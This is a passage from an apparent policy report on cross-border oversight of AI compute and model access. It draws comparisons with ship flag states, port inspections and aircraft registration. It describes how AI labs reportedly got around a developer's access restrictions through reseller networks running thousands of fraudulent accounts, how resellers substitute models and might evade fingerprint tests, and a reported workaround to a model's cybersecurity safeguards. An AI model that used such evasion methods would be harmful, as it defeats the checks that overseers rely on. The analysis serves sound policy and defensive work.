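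The affiliate can sell access to the model without losing the exemption, as long as everyone remains free to download the weights and use them elsewhere. A model that is available only on the developer's own paid platform does not qualify.

The Commission's powers to request changes to a model or its recall are directed at providers, even though a host could stop serving the model within minutes. Requiring every host to document a model it only downloaded would be unreasonable. But a commercial host could reasonably be required to record which model it runs, where it got the weights and who developed them, and to stop offering a model when an authority lawfully orders it to, since it can do all of this without knowing how the model was trained.

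### Developers' own ownership rules

Developers have also set their own limits. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, had long refused to sell in China and some other places, but companies from those places gained access through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to companies under the control of such jurisdictions, wherever they operate, including any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic said it did this because governments could compel the owners to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. A commentator quoted in the Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) called it the first formal, public ban of this kind by a major US AI company.

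This test differs from the one in American chip rules, which depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. If three unrelated Chinese companies each own 20 per cent of a Singaporean start-up, it may have no Chinese ultimate parent, but Anthropic would probably refuse it because Chinese companies together own 60 per cent. The test is harder to apply to indirect stakes. A Chinese company that owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 60 per cent of the customer, controls both but has an economic interest of only 36 per cent in the customer. Anthropic's wording about control probably covers this case, although the announcement does not explain how to calculate the percentage or how Anthropic will verify it.

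OpenAI also keeps its products out of China. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI warns that accessing or reselling its service from unsupported countries may lead to suspension. The warning depends on a customer's location, which is easier to check than its ownership but also easier to disguise.

### Access through resale networks

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI developers allegedly got around the company's restrictions. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

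According to Anthropic, the developers used commercial services that resell access to Claude through large numbers of accounts on Anthropic's own platform and on other companies' clouds. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced accounts that Anthropic closed.

The 24,000 accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A rule that required identity checks only for heavy accounts would have missed many of them. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, matching timing and thousands of similar prompts. A cloud company or reseller that sees only part of the traffic would find this harder, which is a good argument for sharing technical indicators, as Anthropic says it has begun to do.

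Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in its attributions, which it based on IP addresses, data about the requests and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. In Moonshot's case, it says the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. But Anthropic did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check the counts or the attributions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported them as the company's claims. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and used the case to argue for export controls. None of this makes the account false. For this report, the evidence about resale networks is more useful than the names of the companies, because an authority would have the same difficulty with such a network whoever the customer was.

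The case also shows that a ban on Chinese-owned customers works only if the developer knows who the customer is. Here, the customer of record was an account that a reseller controlled. Anthropic has since strengthened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says were the most common routes for fraudulent accounts.

### What unofficial resellers deliver

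A reseller can also mislead its customers about the model, and researchers have tested this more openly. Zhang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models without disclosing their suppliers, including in places where the developers do not offer access themselves. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.) Starting from the published code of research papers, they found 17 such services, which 187 papers had used. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of them, and only one had a valid corporate registration. Four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. An authority would struggle to identify a registrant for most of these services.

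The researchers then audited three of the services in depth. They tested eight models at each by asking a set of questions and comparing the answers with a database of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Some customers who paid for GPT-5 apparently received a small open model.

The 46 per cent figure comes from only three services, so it does not show how many resellers cheat overall. In four of the 11 mismatches, the answers also matched a newer or larger model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, a substitution unlikely to save money. Error in the test probably explains few of the mismatches, because it wrongly flagged only 3 per cent of honest services when the researchers tried it on services they had set up themselves.

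A reseller's model could match the real one and still perform worse. All three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real model, yet they answered about 37 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly, against 84 per cent for Google's own service. The researchers could not establish the cause.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested more services and newer models. They chose 20 resellers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, ten charging less than the official price and ten charging the same or more. For each model they selected 25 questions that the real model usually answers correctly and cheaper models often get wrong. They asked each question five times and compared the results with those from the official service.

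Seven of the ten cheap resellers and two of the other ten differed significantly from the official service on at least one model. At the reseller with the largest gap, 41 per cent of the Opus 5 answers were correct, compared with 100 per cent from Anthropic, counting refusals as errors. A low price is therefore a plausible warning sign, but the sample was not random and was so small that the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

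These differences do not prove that a reseller substituted another model, because it might have added instructions to the prompt or changed a setting. When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of reseller and model had gained or lost a flag. The test can also miss substitution. In simulations that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, it raised a flag only 4 per cent of the time.

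Some discrepancies were in billing. For identical requests, five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text that hosts charge for) than the official service. At an illustrative $5 per million tokens, 60,000 extra tokens would add 30 cents to a request. Wu and colleagues confirmed from account balances that one reseller charged for the extra tokens, but they could not tell whether the reseller had actually added text to the requests. An authority trying to estimate a customer's use of a model from a reseller's bills would face the same problem.

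A regulator could cheaply run a basic test of whether a reseller is serving the model it claims to. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks a model to choose repeatedly from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. Each test takes 250 requests. Once the official model's pattern is on file, a test costs between $0.003 and $0.048, based on the four models priced in the paper. Testing 1,000 resellers at those rates would cost at most about $48. If all 1,000 were honest, however, the test would still flag about 50 of them at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

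If a test flags a reseller, the authority should run a second test and question the reseller before imposing any penalty. A dishonest reseller might recognise the test and send its requests to the real model. Even a perfect test would show only what the reseller sells, and the authority would still need the reseller's records to learn who buys it.

### What control the United States keeps

The United States' unenforced AI Diffusion Rule created a license requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced models, unless those weights were published. Holland & Knight reports that the remote access rule removed this requirement in November 2026, along with a provision that extended it to some weights produced abroad. A developer that sends its weights to a host in another country therefore no longer has to consider that requirement.

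The government keeps some indirect control through its chip licences, which can depend on who will receive the models that the chips train or run. This control has little effect on a host that does not need more American chips.

In June 2026 the government tried a more direct method, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those who work for Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in cybersecurity. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

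The government can evidently stop a model at its source within a day if the developer is American and runs the model itself. The order was also very blunt, because Anthropic did not try to separate customers by nationality. That would have been difficult even with good customer records, since a company's account does not show which of its employees are foreign, and other firms' software may send requests automatically. The order may be a weak precedent, because it is unclear whether it relied on the control over weights, which is no longer in force.

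### The case against identity checks

Identity checks can make such orders more targeted, but they also create serious privacy risks. A prompt can reveal much more than a cloud bill, because people ask models about their illnesses, legal problems and employers. A service that links these prompts to a passport creates a valuable target for thieves and governments. In a chain of three companies, each may hold a copy. Storing identity records separately from prompts, and connecting them only under a legal order, would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

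The danger is greater when the company holding the copy is untrustworthy. Liu and colleagues, also cited in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, examined 428 routers, mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces. Nine inserted malicious code, and 17 accessed the researchers' cloud credentials. If a law required every reseller to collect passports, companies like these would collect them too. A reseller should have to prove its own identity before it may request identity documents from customers.

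Strict checks also exclude legitimate researchers. Most of the researchers behind the 187 papers worked in places such as China, where developers restrict access, and Zhang and colleagues do not regard these researchers' use of unofficial resellers as misconduct in itself. If a developer refuses them access, some will turn to a reseller that may give them the wrong model, and they may then publish results about a model they never tested. This is especially bad for safety research. On one test, an unofficial version of a model appeared twice as harmful as the official one, and on others the unofficial versions appeared safer than they should have.

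EU rules limit what developers of open models can ask of users. The European Commission accepts user verification for safety and security, provided it does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. But it treats collecting personal data as a form of payment unless the data serve only the model's security and bring no commercial gain. A developer that collected names to comply with another country's export rules might therefore lose the open-source exemption.

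The best place for strict checks is probably the reseller's account with the developer or host. There are far fewer resellers than users, they handle the most traffic, and a company that resells access can't reasonably object to disclosing its name and owners. Ordinary users could continue to provide only the payment details they already give, unless their accounts show signs of coordinated use. These checks would not stop a reseller that pretends to be 20,000 ordinary customers, which only monitoring by the developer or host is likely to detect.

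The value of any check on users of an open-weight model depends on the model's size. The largest models need several expensive chips, so most people use them through a host, which can question its customers. A small model runs on a laptop, so a user who does not want to answer a host's questions can download it instead.

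## Letting a private or foreign body run the oversight

Few governments have enough inspectors to check data halls, customer files and resellers themselves. The rest can hand their register or their inspections to a company or another state. Shipping and aviation authorities have done both for decades, with mixed results.

### Ships and their flag states

A ship takes its nationality from the state that registers it, known as the flag state. Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each state decide which ships may fly its flag, but requires a "genuine link" between the ship and the state. Article 94 requires the flag state to effectively control its ships in administrative, technical and social matters, such as safety and working conditions. The link is meant to make states carry out these duties more effectively, according to *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration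 matters* by the UN's shipping agency, the IMO.

The convention does not define the link, and many states run open registries, which accept owners with no connection to the country. The leading ones, in Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, account for over 40 per cent of the world's shipping capacity, according to *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, a study by the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank.

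A flag state can hire a company based abroad to run its ship register. Liberia's registry company, LISCR, gives an address in Dulles, Virginia, in its *LEG 113 Meeting Summary*. In 2018, Gabon gave Intershipping Services, a company in the United Arab Emirates, exclusive authority over its international register. An Intershipping affiliate in Mumbai handles registrations for Comoros, according to PortNews. An official with a question about a Comoros ship may therefore have to ask an Indian company that belongs to an Emirati one, although Comoros remains legally responsible.

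Private companies also carry out many of the technical inspections. A classification society surveys a ship's hull and machinery against its own rules, and a flag state can authorise it to issue the official safety certificates. IMO's non-binding *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships* (2026) advise flag states to set clear procedures for choosing these societies and to pay for enough staff to monitor them. Monitoring matters because the shipowner normally chooses and pays the society, so a strict society can lose business to a lenient one.

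### Inspections in port

Countries can inspect foreign ships that visit their ports, without relying on the ships' flag states. In 1982, fourteen European countries agreed to coordinate these inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU), which now has 27 members. Their inspectors can order repairs and detain a ship until the owner makes them. In 2025, the detention rate was 4.18 per cent, and members banned a ship from their ports in 19 cases (Paris MoU, 2026).

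The group also publishes a white, a grey and a black list of flags, based on three years of inspections. These figures come from Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), with the rates calculated from them:

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
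| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |
| Gabon | Fewer than 30 | – | – | Not listed |

Companies abroad handle registrations for both Liberia and Comoros, yet Liberia's detention rate is less than a fifth of Comoros's. Outsourcing therefore does not by itself make a register bad. Liberia probably does better partly because many of its customers need access to European ports. The lists affect each ship's risk rating, so a poorly ranked flag can bring shipowners more inspections and delays. The group ranks classification societies by the same formula, which gives them a reason to be careful even when a shipowner would prefer otherwise.

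The lists measure safety and working conditions, and inspectors mostly find faults such as defective fire doors. A well-maintained tanker can pass inspection while carrying sanctioned oil for an owner nobody can identify. Panama returned to the white list in July 2026 even though its registry had faced criticism for harbouring such tankers, according to The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU "White List"*. Liberia and the Marshall Islands score well too, but C4ADS (2026), a US research group, found that they disclose almost nothing about the companies that own ships there. Liberia's corporate registry did not reply when C4ADS asked for documents verifying a company.

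Gabon is missing from the table's source because the group ranks only flags with at least 30 inspections in three years. The group's inspectors never board a tanker that sails only between ports outside the group, so a flag popular with such tankers can have too few inspections to be ranked.

### The sanctions-evading fleet

Gabon's absence matters because of the shadow fleet, the mostly old tankers with hidden owners that carry oil for Russia, Iran and North Korea in breach of sanctions. When Liberia removed tankers belonging to Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, Gabon quickly registered them. RUSI found that a ship expelled from one register can often get a new flag within days. Governments had imposed sanctions on about 700 vessels in the year before the 2025 study.

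One tanker has sailed under the flags of Hong Kong, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, St Kitts and Nevis, Mongolia, Gabon, Djibouti and finally Russia, according to The Maritime Executive's *Your Papers, Please* (2026). Estonia detained it in April 2025, when it was called Kiwala, because Djibouti had no record of it. Investigators can follow a ship through changes of flag and name because its IMO number stays with it for life.

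Registries have few obligations to help one another. When RUSI wrote, only 13 belonged to a voluntary database for sharing information about problem ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits flag states but cannot force them to correct the problems it finds. Gonzalo Saiz, who co-wrote the RUSI study, told Lloyd's List (*Systemic enforcement gaps let shadow fleet operate with impunity*) that a registry can make "a quick buck" by ignoring wrongdoing.

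RUSI's main proposal is for FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, to examine ship registers when it evaluates countries. A poor FATF rating makes banks and investors more cautious about a country, so it has more effect than an IMO audit. Private operators would have to pass "fit and proper" tests, and the states where they are based would share responsibility for them. The UAE, for example, would be partly responsible for a Dubai company that registers ships for Gabon. FATF's regional body for Asia and the Pacific has already begun examining registers. In 2024 it called the Marshall Islands' registry "well regulated" and found that Nauru had too little oversight of its registry.

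RUSI acknowledges that the proposal would reach Russia's tankers only indirectly, because FATF's sanctions standards cover UN sanctions, which concern North Korea and Iran. For faster results, RUSI's 2026 commentary *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* proposes that the EU and the UK publish their own list of high-risk registries. Most banks do not use the port inspection lists, but they already screen customers against government lists.

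Events since the spring of 2025 suggest that pressure on registries has some effect. In July 2025 the EU and the UK sanctioned Intershipping Services, as The Maritime Executive's *EU Sanctions Operator of the Comoros and Gabon Flag Registries* (2025) reported. Comoros then registered fewer tankers, according to a study by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) summarised in The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched*. Panama also cut the number of shadow fleet vessels on its register by nearly two-thirds from May 2025.

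CREA counted 107 tankers that moved to Russia's own flag between January 2025 and June 2026, 93 of them already under sanctions. More than half had used a false flag between registers, claiming a nationality no state had given them. A navy may board a falsely flagged ship because it is legally stateless, but boarding a Russian ship risks a confrontation with Russia. The pressure therefore closed the weak registers and moved part of the fleet to a state unwilling to help. Russia may not want responsibility for many ageing tankers, and only three joined its register in June 2026.

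The number of ships flying false flags in Russia's shadow fleet fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 in June 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Europe's crackdown halves shadow fleet ships sailing under false flags, report says*. The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* reports that the IMO listed 580 falsely flagged vessels worldwide in mid-2026, up from 470 at the end of 2025. Much of the false flagging is in the Iranian oil trade, where the data firm Windward estimates that 62 per cent of the roughly 430 tankers fly false flags.

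### Operators that keep going after dismissal

A registry operator may keep registering ships after the state dismisses it. On 4 November 2026 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a network based in India that issued flags in the names of several countries. *Iranian Shadow Fleet Reliance on False Flags for Sanctions Evasion* (2026), an alert from OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, explains that the network began by providing legitimate services for Dominica, Guyana, Eswatini and Nicaragua. These countries revoked its authority because of corruption and other warning signs, such as flags for shadow fleet ships. In several cases the network continued to register ships long after the country had publicly denounced it.

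Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Targets Fraudulent Ship Registries Used by Iran's Shadow Fleet*, gives a different account of how the fraud began, in which the network was trying to impersonate Dominica's authorities as early as 2014. The difference affects the remedy, because a contract can require a former operator to hand over its files and website but cannot stop a stranger from building a convincing copy. In both cases, it helps to have a public page on the government's own website where anyone can look up a certificate, as IMO's guidelines recommend. The guidelines also advise states to define in a formal contract what a private operator may do and how the government will supervise it.

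### Aircraft and Article 83 bis

Aviation delegates oversight more precisely. Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, the state where an aircraft is registered is responsible for its safety. This is awkward when a leasing company registers an aircraft in one country and an airline flies it from another, so Article 83 bis lets the state of registry transfer some or all of four duties to the airline's home state by agreement. These duties concern the rules of the air, radio licences, airworthiness certificates and crew licences.

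The state of registry is no longer responsible for the duties it transfers. Other countries do not have to recognise the transfer until the two states have either registered and published their agreement or notified those countries directly. An inspector at a foreign airport can then find out which state is responsible for the pilot's licence and which for the condition of the engines.

Bermuda had such an agreement with Russia. In March 2022 it covered more than 700 Bermuda-registered aircraft flown by 30 Russian operators, according to Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority's *Article 83bis Agreement Bermuda-Russian Federation* (2022). Bermuda had transferred responsibility for crew licensing and the rules of the air to Russia but kept responsibility for airworthiness, which requires inspections, maintenance records and up-to-date instructions from the manufacturer.

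EU, US and UK sanctions after Russia's invasion of Ukraine made that duty impossible to perform. *The Provisional Suspension of Certificates of Airworthiness* (Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority, 2022) lists the reasons. Bermuda's inspectors could not safely enter Russia, and the sanctions restricted their audits. Airbus and Boeing could no longer supply safety data to Russian airlines, approved repair firms had to limit their work, and parts were scarce. Bermuda suspended all the airworthiness certificates from 23:59 UTC on 12 March, about two weeks after the first of the EU measures cited in the document. For aircraft already in the air, the suspension took effect on landing.

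This decision legally grounded the fleet, but Bermuda could not enforce it inside Russia. Bermuda already knew that some aircraft had kept flying after their leases ended and their certificates lapsed. Then, on 15 March, the Russian government apparently ordered the agreement suspended. *Bermuda Suspends Russian Airlines' Airworthiness Certificates* (2022), from the aviation news service AIN, reports that a "significant number" of aircraft would effectively have to be re-registered in Russia to operate.

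Bermuda removes an aircraft from its register only when the owner asks. If Russia registered an aircraft without the owner's consent, the aircraft would be on two registers at once, which the Chicago Convention does not allow. Most of the financial risk fell on the foreign leasing companies, whose hundreds of jets stood to lose value (Palazzo, 2022, *Bermuda suspends certification of Russian aircraft*). Some companies recovered aircraft and others did not, depending on how far the country where the aircraft was located cooperated (Government of Bermuda, *Impact of the Sanction Regime against Russia*).

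Bermuda had delegated sensibly, giving away the easier duties and keeping the most important one, but it could do little to carry out that duty without access to the aircraft. It could only announce that it no longer vouched for them, which mattered to airports and insurers abroad but much less to a Russian airline flying within Russia.

### How far compute resembles ships and aircraft

The greatest difference between ships and chips is that ships travel to ports where other countries can inspect them. A French official can board a tanker registered in Comoros when it docks in Marseille, without asking Comoros. Such inspections have done more than any other check to make good ship registers worth having. In the invented chain, a user in country D can use the affiliate's 800 chips every day, but the chips stay in country C, and only country C can send an inspector into the data hall. Country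 C is in effect both the flag state and the port state, so nobody can check its work without its permission.

Inspections would also reveal less of what matters for AI than they do for ships. A port inspector can test a fire door but cannot tell who owns the ship by inspecting it. AI oversight depends more on the user's identity, and port inspections have been bad at establishing that kind of fact.

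A data centre is harder to move than a ship. A tanker can change its flag within days without altering its route, but an operator that has paid for a building and a grid connection cannot easily leave when the host country starts demanding information. Host countries therefore have more power than flag states once the data centre is built. Before then, they compete for the investment and may promise to demand very little. The data centre's customers can still leave at any time, and one that only runs finished models may need just hours to switch to a data centre in another country. A ship also keeps its IMO number when it changes its flag, while a customer can open its next account through a new company with no visible connection to the old one.

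Like aircraft, chips depend on suppliers for spare parts, software updates, cooling equipment and eventually replacements, and most advanced chips come from a few companies. But withholding these supplies works slowly on a data centre. An airliner without approved maintenance can become dangerous to everyone on board, whereas a broken chip stops working and leaves the others running. If 5 per cent of the affiliate's working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 686 of the original 800 would still work after three years. An exporting country can therefore limit a data centre's growth much more easily than it can shut it down. Cutting the power would shut it down at once, but only the host country can order that.

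Ships need outside finance, and they need insurance to enter many ports. New data centres also borrow heavily, so RUSI's idea of a list that banks would use might work for compute too. The blacklisting of Megaspeed made at least one Malaysian banker unwilling to lend to companies on the list. A customer that has already paid for its machines is less exposed to this pressure.

Under pressure, shadow fleet tankers moved to Russia's flag and leased aircraft moved to Russia's register. If a developer in a covered country could no longer rent compute abroad, it might similarly use data centres at home, where foreign authorities would learn even less about it. An export control authority could count that as a success if the chips at home were worse, but an authority that mainly wanted to know who was training powerful models would lose its source of information.

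### Private auditors

Avellar and Grunewald's proposal that BIS accredit private auditors closely resembles the use of classification societies in shipping. Port authorities still trust those societies partly because the ports check their work and publish the results. Nobody would check a data centre auditor's work in this way unless BIS arranged it.

BIS could re-inspect a random sample of the sites that each auditor had passed. Suppose an auditor approves 200 halls in a year and overlooks missing chips in 20 of them. If BIS revisits 20 of the 200 at random, it has about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one hall with missing chips. It could then publish each auditor's error rate. BIS would need the host country's consent to re-inspect, and it should get that consent before it accepts the auditor's first certificate, because Bermuda lost its access when it most needed to inspect.

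If the data centre pays the auditor, it should not also choose the auditor. BIS could assign auditors from a list and set the fee. Certificates should exist only as entries in BIS's own database, so that a dismissed auditor cannot keep issuing them. Suppliers could look up a site in the database before shipping chips.

An auditor with access only to the data hall could confirm the number of chips, but a reader might wrongly take the certificate as approval of the provider's customers. The certificate should therefore state whether the auditor checked the machines, the provider's customer files, or both.

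### Registers that host countries keep

A host country that keeps a register of AI data centres, as Malaysia plans to do, has a better claim to effective control than most flag states, because the buildings stand on its territory and it can fine the operators or cut off their electricity. But it also gains tax revenue, jobs and electricity sales from the sites, which gives it a stronger financial reason to be lenient than a ship registry has from its fees.

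Other governments should therefore have some way to test a host's entries before treating them as proof. Several exporting and host countries could agree to inspect one another's sites and publish the results, as the Paris group does for ships. The small number of sites would be a problem, because under the Paris group's minimum of 30 inspections in three years, a host with ten AI data centres would appear on the list only if foreign inspectors visited every one of them every year. Ranking operators instead of hosts might be more useful, since the largest operators have sites in many countries. The ranking should also reflect whether operators can name their tenants and large customers, or it would repeat the mistake of rating a flag highly while the ships' owners remain unknown.

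Countries B and C in the invented chain could divide the work as states do under Article 83 bis. Country C would count the chips in the hall, and country B, where the leasing firm is based, would check the firm's customer files. If they published the agreement, an official in country D would know which of them to ask. If country C later stopped admitting visitors, country B should promptly announce that it can no longer vouch for the 800 chips, as Bermuda did for its aircraft. Suppliers and lenders could act on the announcement, though it would not affect the machines.

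Governments can also refuse to rely on a bad register. *From Flags of Convenience to Flags of Deceit*, an article on the law of the sea, argues that states may decline to recognise the flags of countries unwilling to control their ships. Shipping lawyers may dispute that, because recognition affects a ship's right to sail. Export authorities don't face this difficulty with data centres, because they can already disregard a host country's register when deciding whether to license more chips.

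## Enforcing against a party abroad

An authority can decide on its own to ignore a bad register, but it is harder to make a company in another country hand over records, pay a fine or stop using its machines, because the authority's officials have no powers there. They have to work through somebody they can reach, such as a representative, a supplier or another government.

### Grounds for jurisdiction

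A state's strongest claim to authority is over what happens in its territory, so country C has the strongest claim over the data hall in the invented chain. Richardson and colleagues note that the territorial principle also covers conduct that has substantial effects inside a country. Country D could therefore claim authority over the affiliate because people in country D use its model, but it would still have nobody to arrest.

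A state can give orders to companies of its nationality wherever they operate. The United States gains most from this. American companies operate 18 per cent of the foreign data centre projects in Richardson and colleagues' survey, but those projects account for 48 per cent of the total investment, compared with 5 per cent for Chinese operators. Both countries have laws that compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad. Washington could probably learn less than the 48 per cent suggests, because the survey counts Equinix as an operator, and Equinix mainly rents space to tenants who run their own machines.

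The third ground is control of the product. The United States claims authority over advanced chips because American companies design them or because factories need American technology to make them, and it maintains that claim through every resale. The claim therefore covers the leasing firm in country B, even though the firm is not American and has never done business in the United States.

Governments in South-east Asia have responded differently to this claim. Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), although it expects companies there to take such controls into account. Malaysia said the same month that its data centres must comply with the American rules, CNA reported.

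Two governments may both have grounds to regulate a company and give it contradictory orders. American rules may require a data centre operator to stop serving a Chinese customer, while China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out a foreign government's discriminatory measures against them. The operator can ignore such a lawsuit if it has no assets in China, but not if it has a Chinese parent. In practice, a company will usually obey the government that can harm it more, regardless of which has the better legal claim.

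### Seven levers

The table lists the main enforcement measures roughly in order of reach, from sending a letter to someone in the authority's own country to cutting power to the data hall. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Lever | Legal basis | Speed | Cost to the authority | Harm to uninvolved customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to the local representative | The law that requires the appointment | Days | Low | None if the order concerns one account |
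| Fine | The regulator's powers at home; collecting abroad usually needs a foreign court | Months to impose, years to collect | Moderate, or high if the company contests it | Little |
| Suspension by the upstream provider | The provider's contract, or an order to a provider within reach | Hours to days | Low | High if a reseller's customers share one account |
| Denial of chips and servicing | Control of the product | Years to take full effect | Licensing staff, and lost sales for exporters | Low at first, rising as machines fail |
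| Blacklisting | Export control or sanctions law | Immediate once published, but slow to prepare | Investigation and diplomatic friction | High for the listed company's other customers |
| Market exclusion | Authority over sales on its own territory | Days to months | Its own citizens lose the service | High for local users, none elsewhere |
| Action by the host state | Territory | Hours once the host agrees | Whatever the host wants in return | One rack or a whole hall, depending on the order |

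An order to the representative is the best first step, since it takes little effort and can be limited to one customer. It fails if the representative has no power to act or, as under most of the laws compared earlier, is not liable for the company's breaches. The authority then has to put pressure on the company itself.

### Fines that nobody collects

Data protection regulators have the most experience of fining companies that have no office in the EU. In May 2021 the Dutch regulator announced a €525,000 fine against Locatefamily.com, a website that published people's names, addresses and telephone numbers. The site had not appointed a representative in the EU, so people who wanted their details removed had nobody there to contact. The regulator threatened a further €20,000 for every two weeks the site went without a representative, up to €120,000. There appears to be no public record that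 the site paid.

Clearview AI, an American company, built a face recognition database from photographs it collected on the internet. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, mainly because it had no legal basis for processing Europeans' biometric data. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it had complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to €95.7 million. Clearview argued that it had no offices or customers in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. By October 2025, when the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria, the regulators had apparently collected nothing.

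Clearview was largely right about enforcement, because American courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines. But it settled with people who sued it in the United States, giving them a claim to 23 per cent of the company's value. That claim was then estimated to be worth about $50 million. Establishing jurisdiction can also take years. The United Kingdom fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022, a tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because it found the case was outside the regulator's jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025.

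Raising the maximum fine does little when a company abroad is unlikely to pay it. If the company thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of having to pay, a fine of €525,000 has an expected cost of €10,500. Making the fine ten times larger would raise that to €105,000, while raising the chance of payment to 50 per cent would raise it to €262,500. A deposit at registration would make payment more likely, as would a law that lets the authority collect the fine from money local customers owe the company.

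The Dutch regulator also warned Dutch organisations that they could be fined heavily for using Clearview, and considered pursuing the company's directors personally. Warning customers is the more useful approach for AI models, because an offshore host sells to customers the authority can reach. These two cases are among the hardest, because neither company depended on European revenue. A fine has more force against a model host that earns a tenth of its income in the EU and wants to keep earning it.

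### Pressure through suppliers

An upstream provider can suspend service quickly because it doesn't need to go to court. The leasing firm could lock the affiliate out of all 800 chips in an afternoon, and the affiliate could close the reseller's account just as quickly. Because closing a reseller's account cuts off all its customers, an authority should first ask the reseller to close the account in question, give it a short deadline, and approach the upstream provider only if it refuses. A written order protects a provider that might otherwise be sued for breach of contract.

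Denying chips works slowly, and the United States has recently directed some of its pressure at countries. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, the United States will monitor countries that tolerate evasion of the remote access rule and could impose broader trade or import restrictions on them. The threat may persuade a host government to act, but it also gives that government a reason to look for chips elsewhere.

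Blacklisting a company could cause its hardware to pass to another blacklisted company. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* reports that the collateral Speedmatrix pledged to Alibaba's subsidiary Apex includes its IT equipment. If the listing makes Speedmatrix insolvent, Apex may have a claim to the servers. Apex is also blacklisted and would need an American licence to receive them, but a Malaysian insolvency court might not treat American export law as a reason to refuse a creditor.

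### Excluding a model from the market

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a provider and, if those are not enough, test the model through the provider's interface or with access to the source code. It can then ask the provider to correct a breach or reduce a serious risk, and if necessary to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

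The Commission did not appear to have announced a fine or recall under these powers by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of how it will use them, because four months is a short time for such a case, the first requests for documents may well be confidential, and providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

If the affiliate in the invented chain ignored the Commission, a fine could go uncollected, like Clearview's. National authorities could still order products built on the model off the market, because the companies that sell those products are in the EU. Such an order would hurt a firm that had built a harmless translation tool on the model, and it would not stop people in the EU from using the affiliate's own website.

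Earlier cases involving DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, suggest that exclusion works when regulators can act through app stores. In January 2025 DeepSeek told Italy's privacy regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea's regulator had more success the following month. DeepSeek had appointed a Korean representative and admitted neglecting parts of Korean privacy law, and it agreed to suspend new downloads. Downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek made changes. In both countries the most effective control was over the app stores, which are run by two large companies that obey local law. A reseller that offers access through an ordinary website has no such company between it and its users.

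### Malaysia's advice to its data centres

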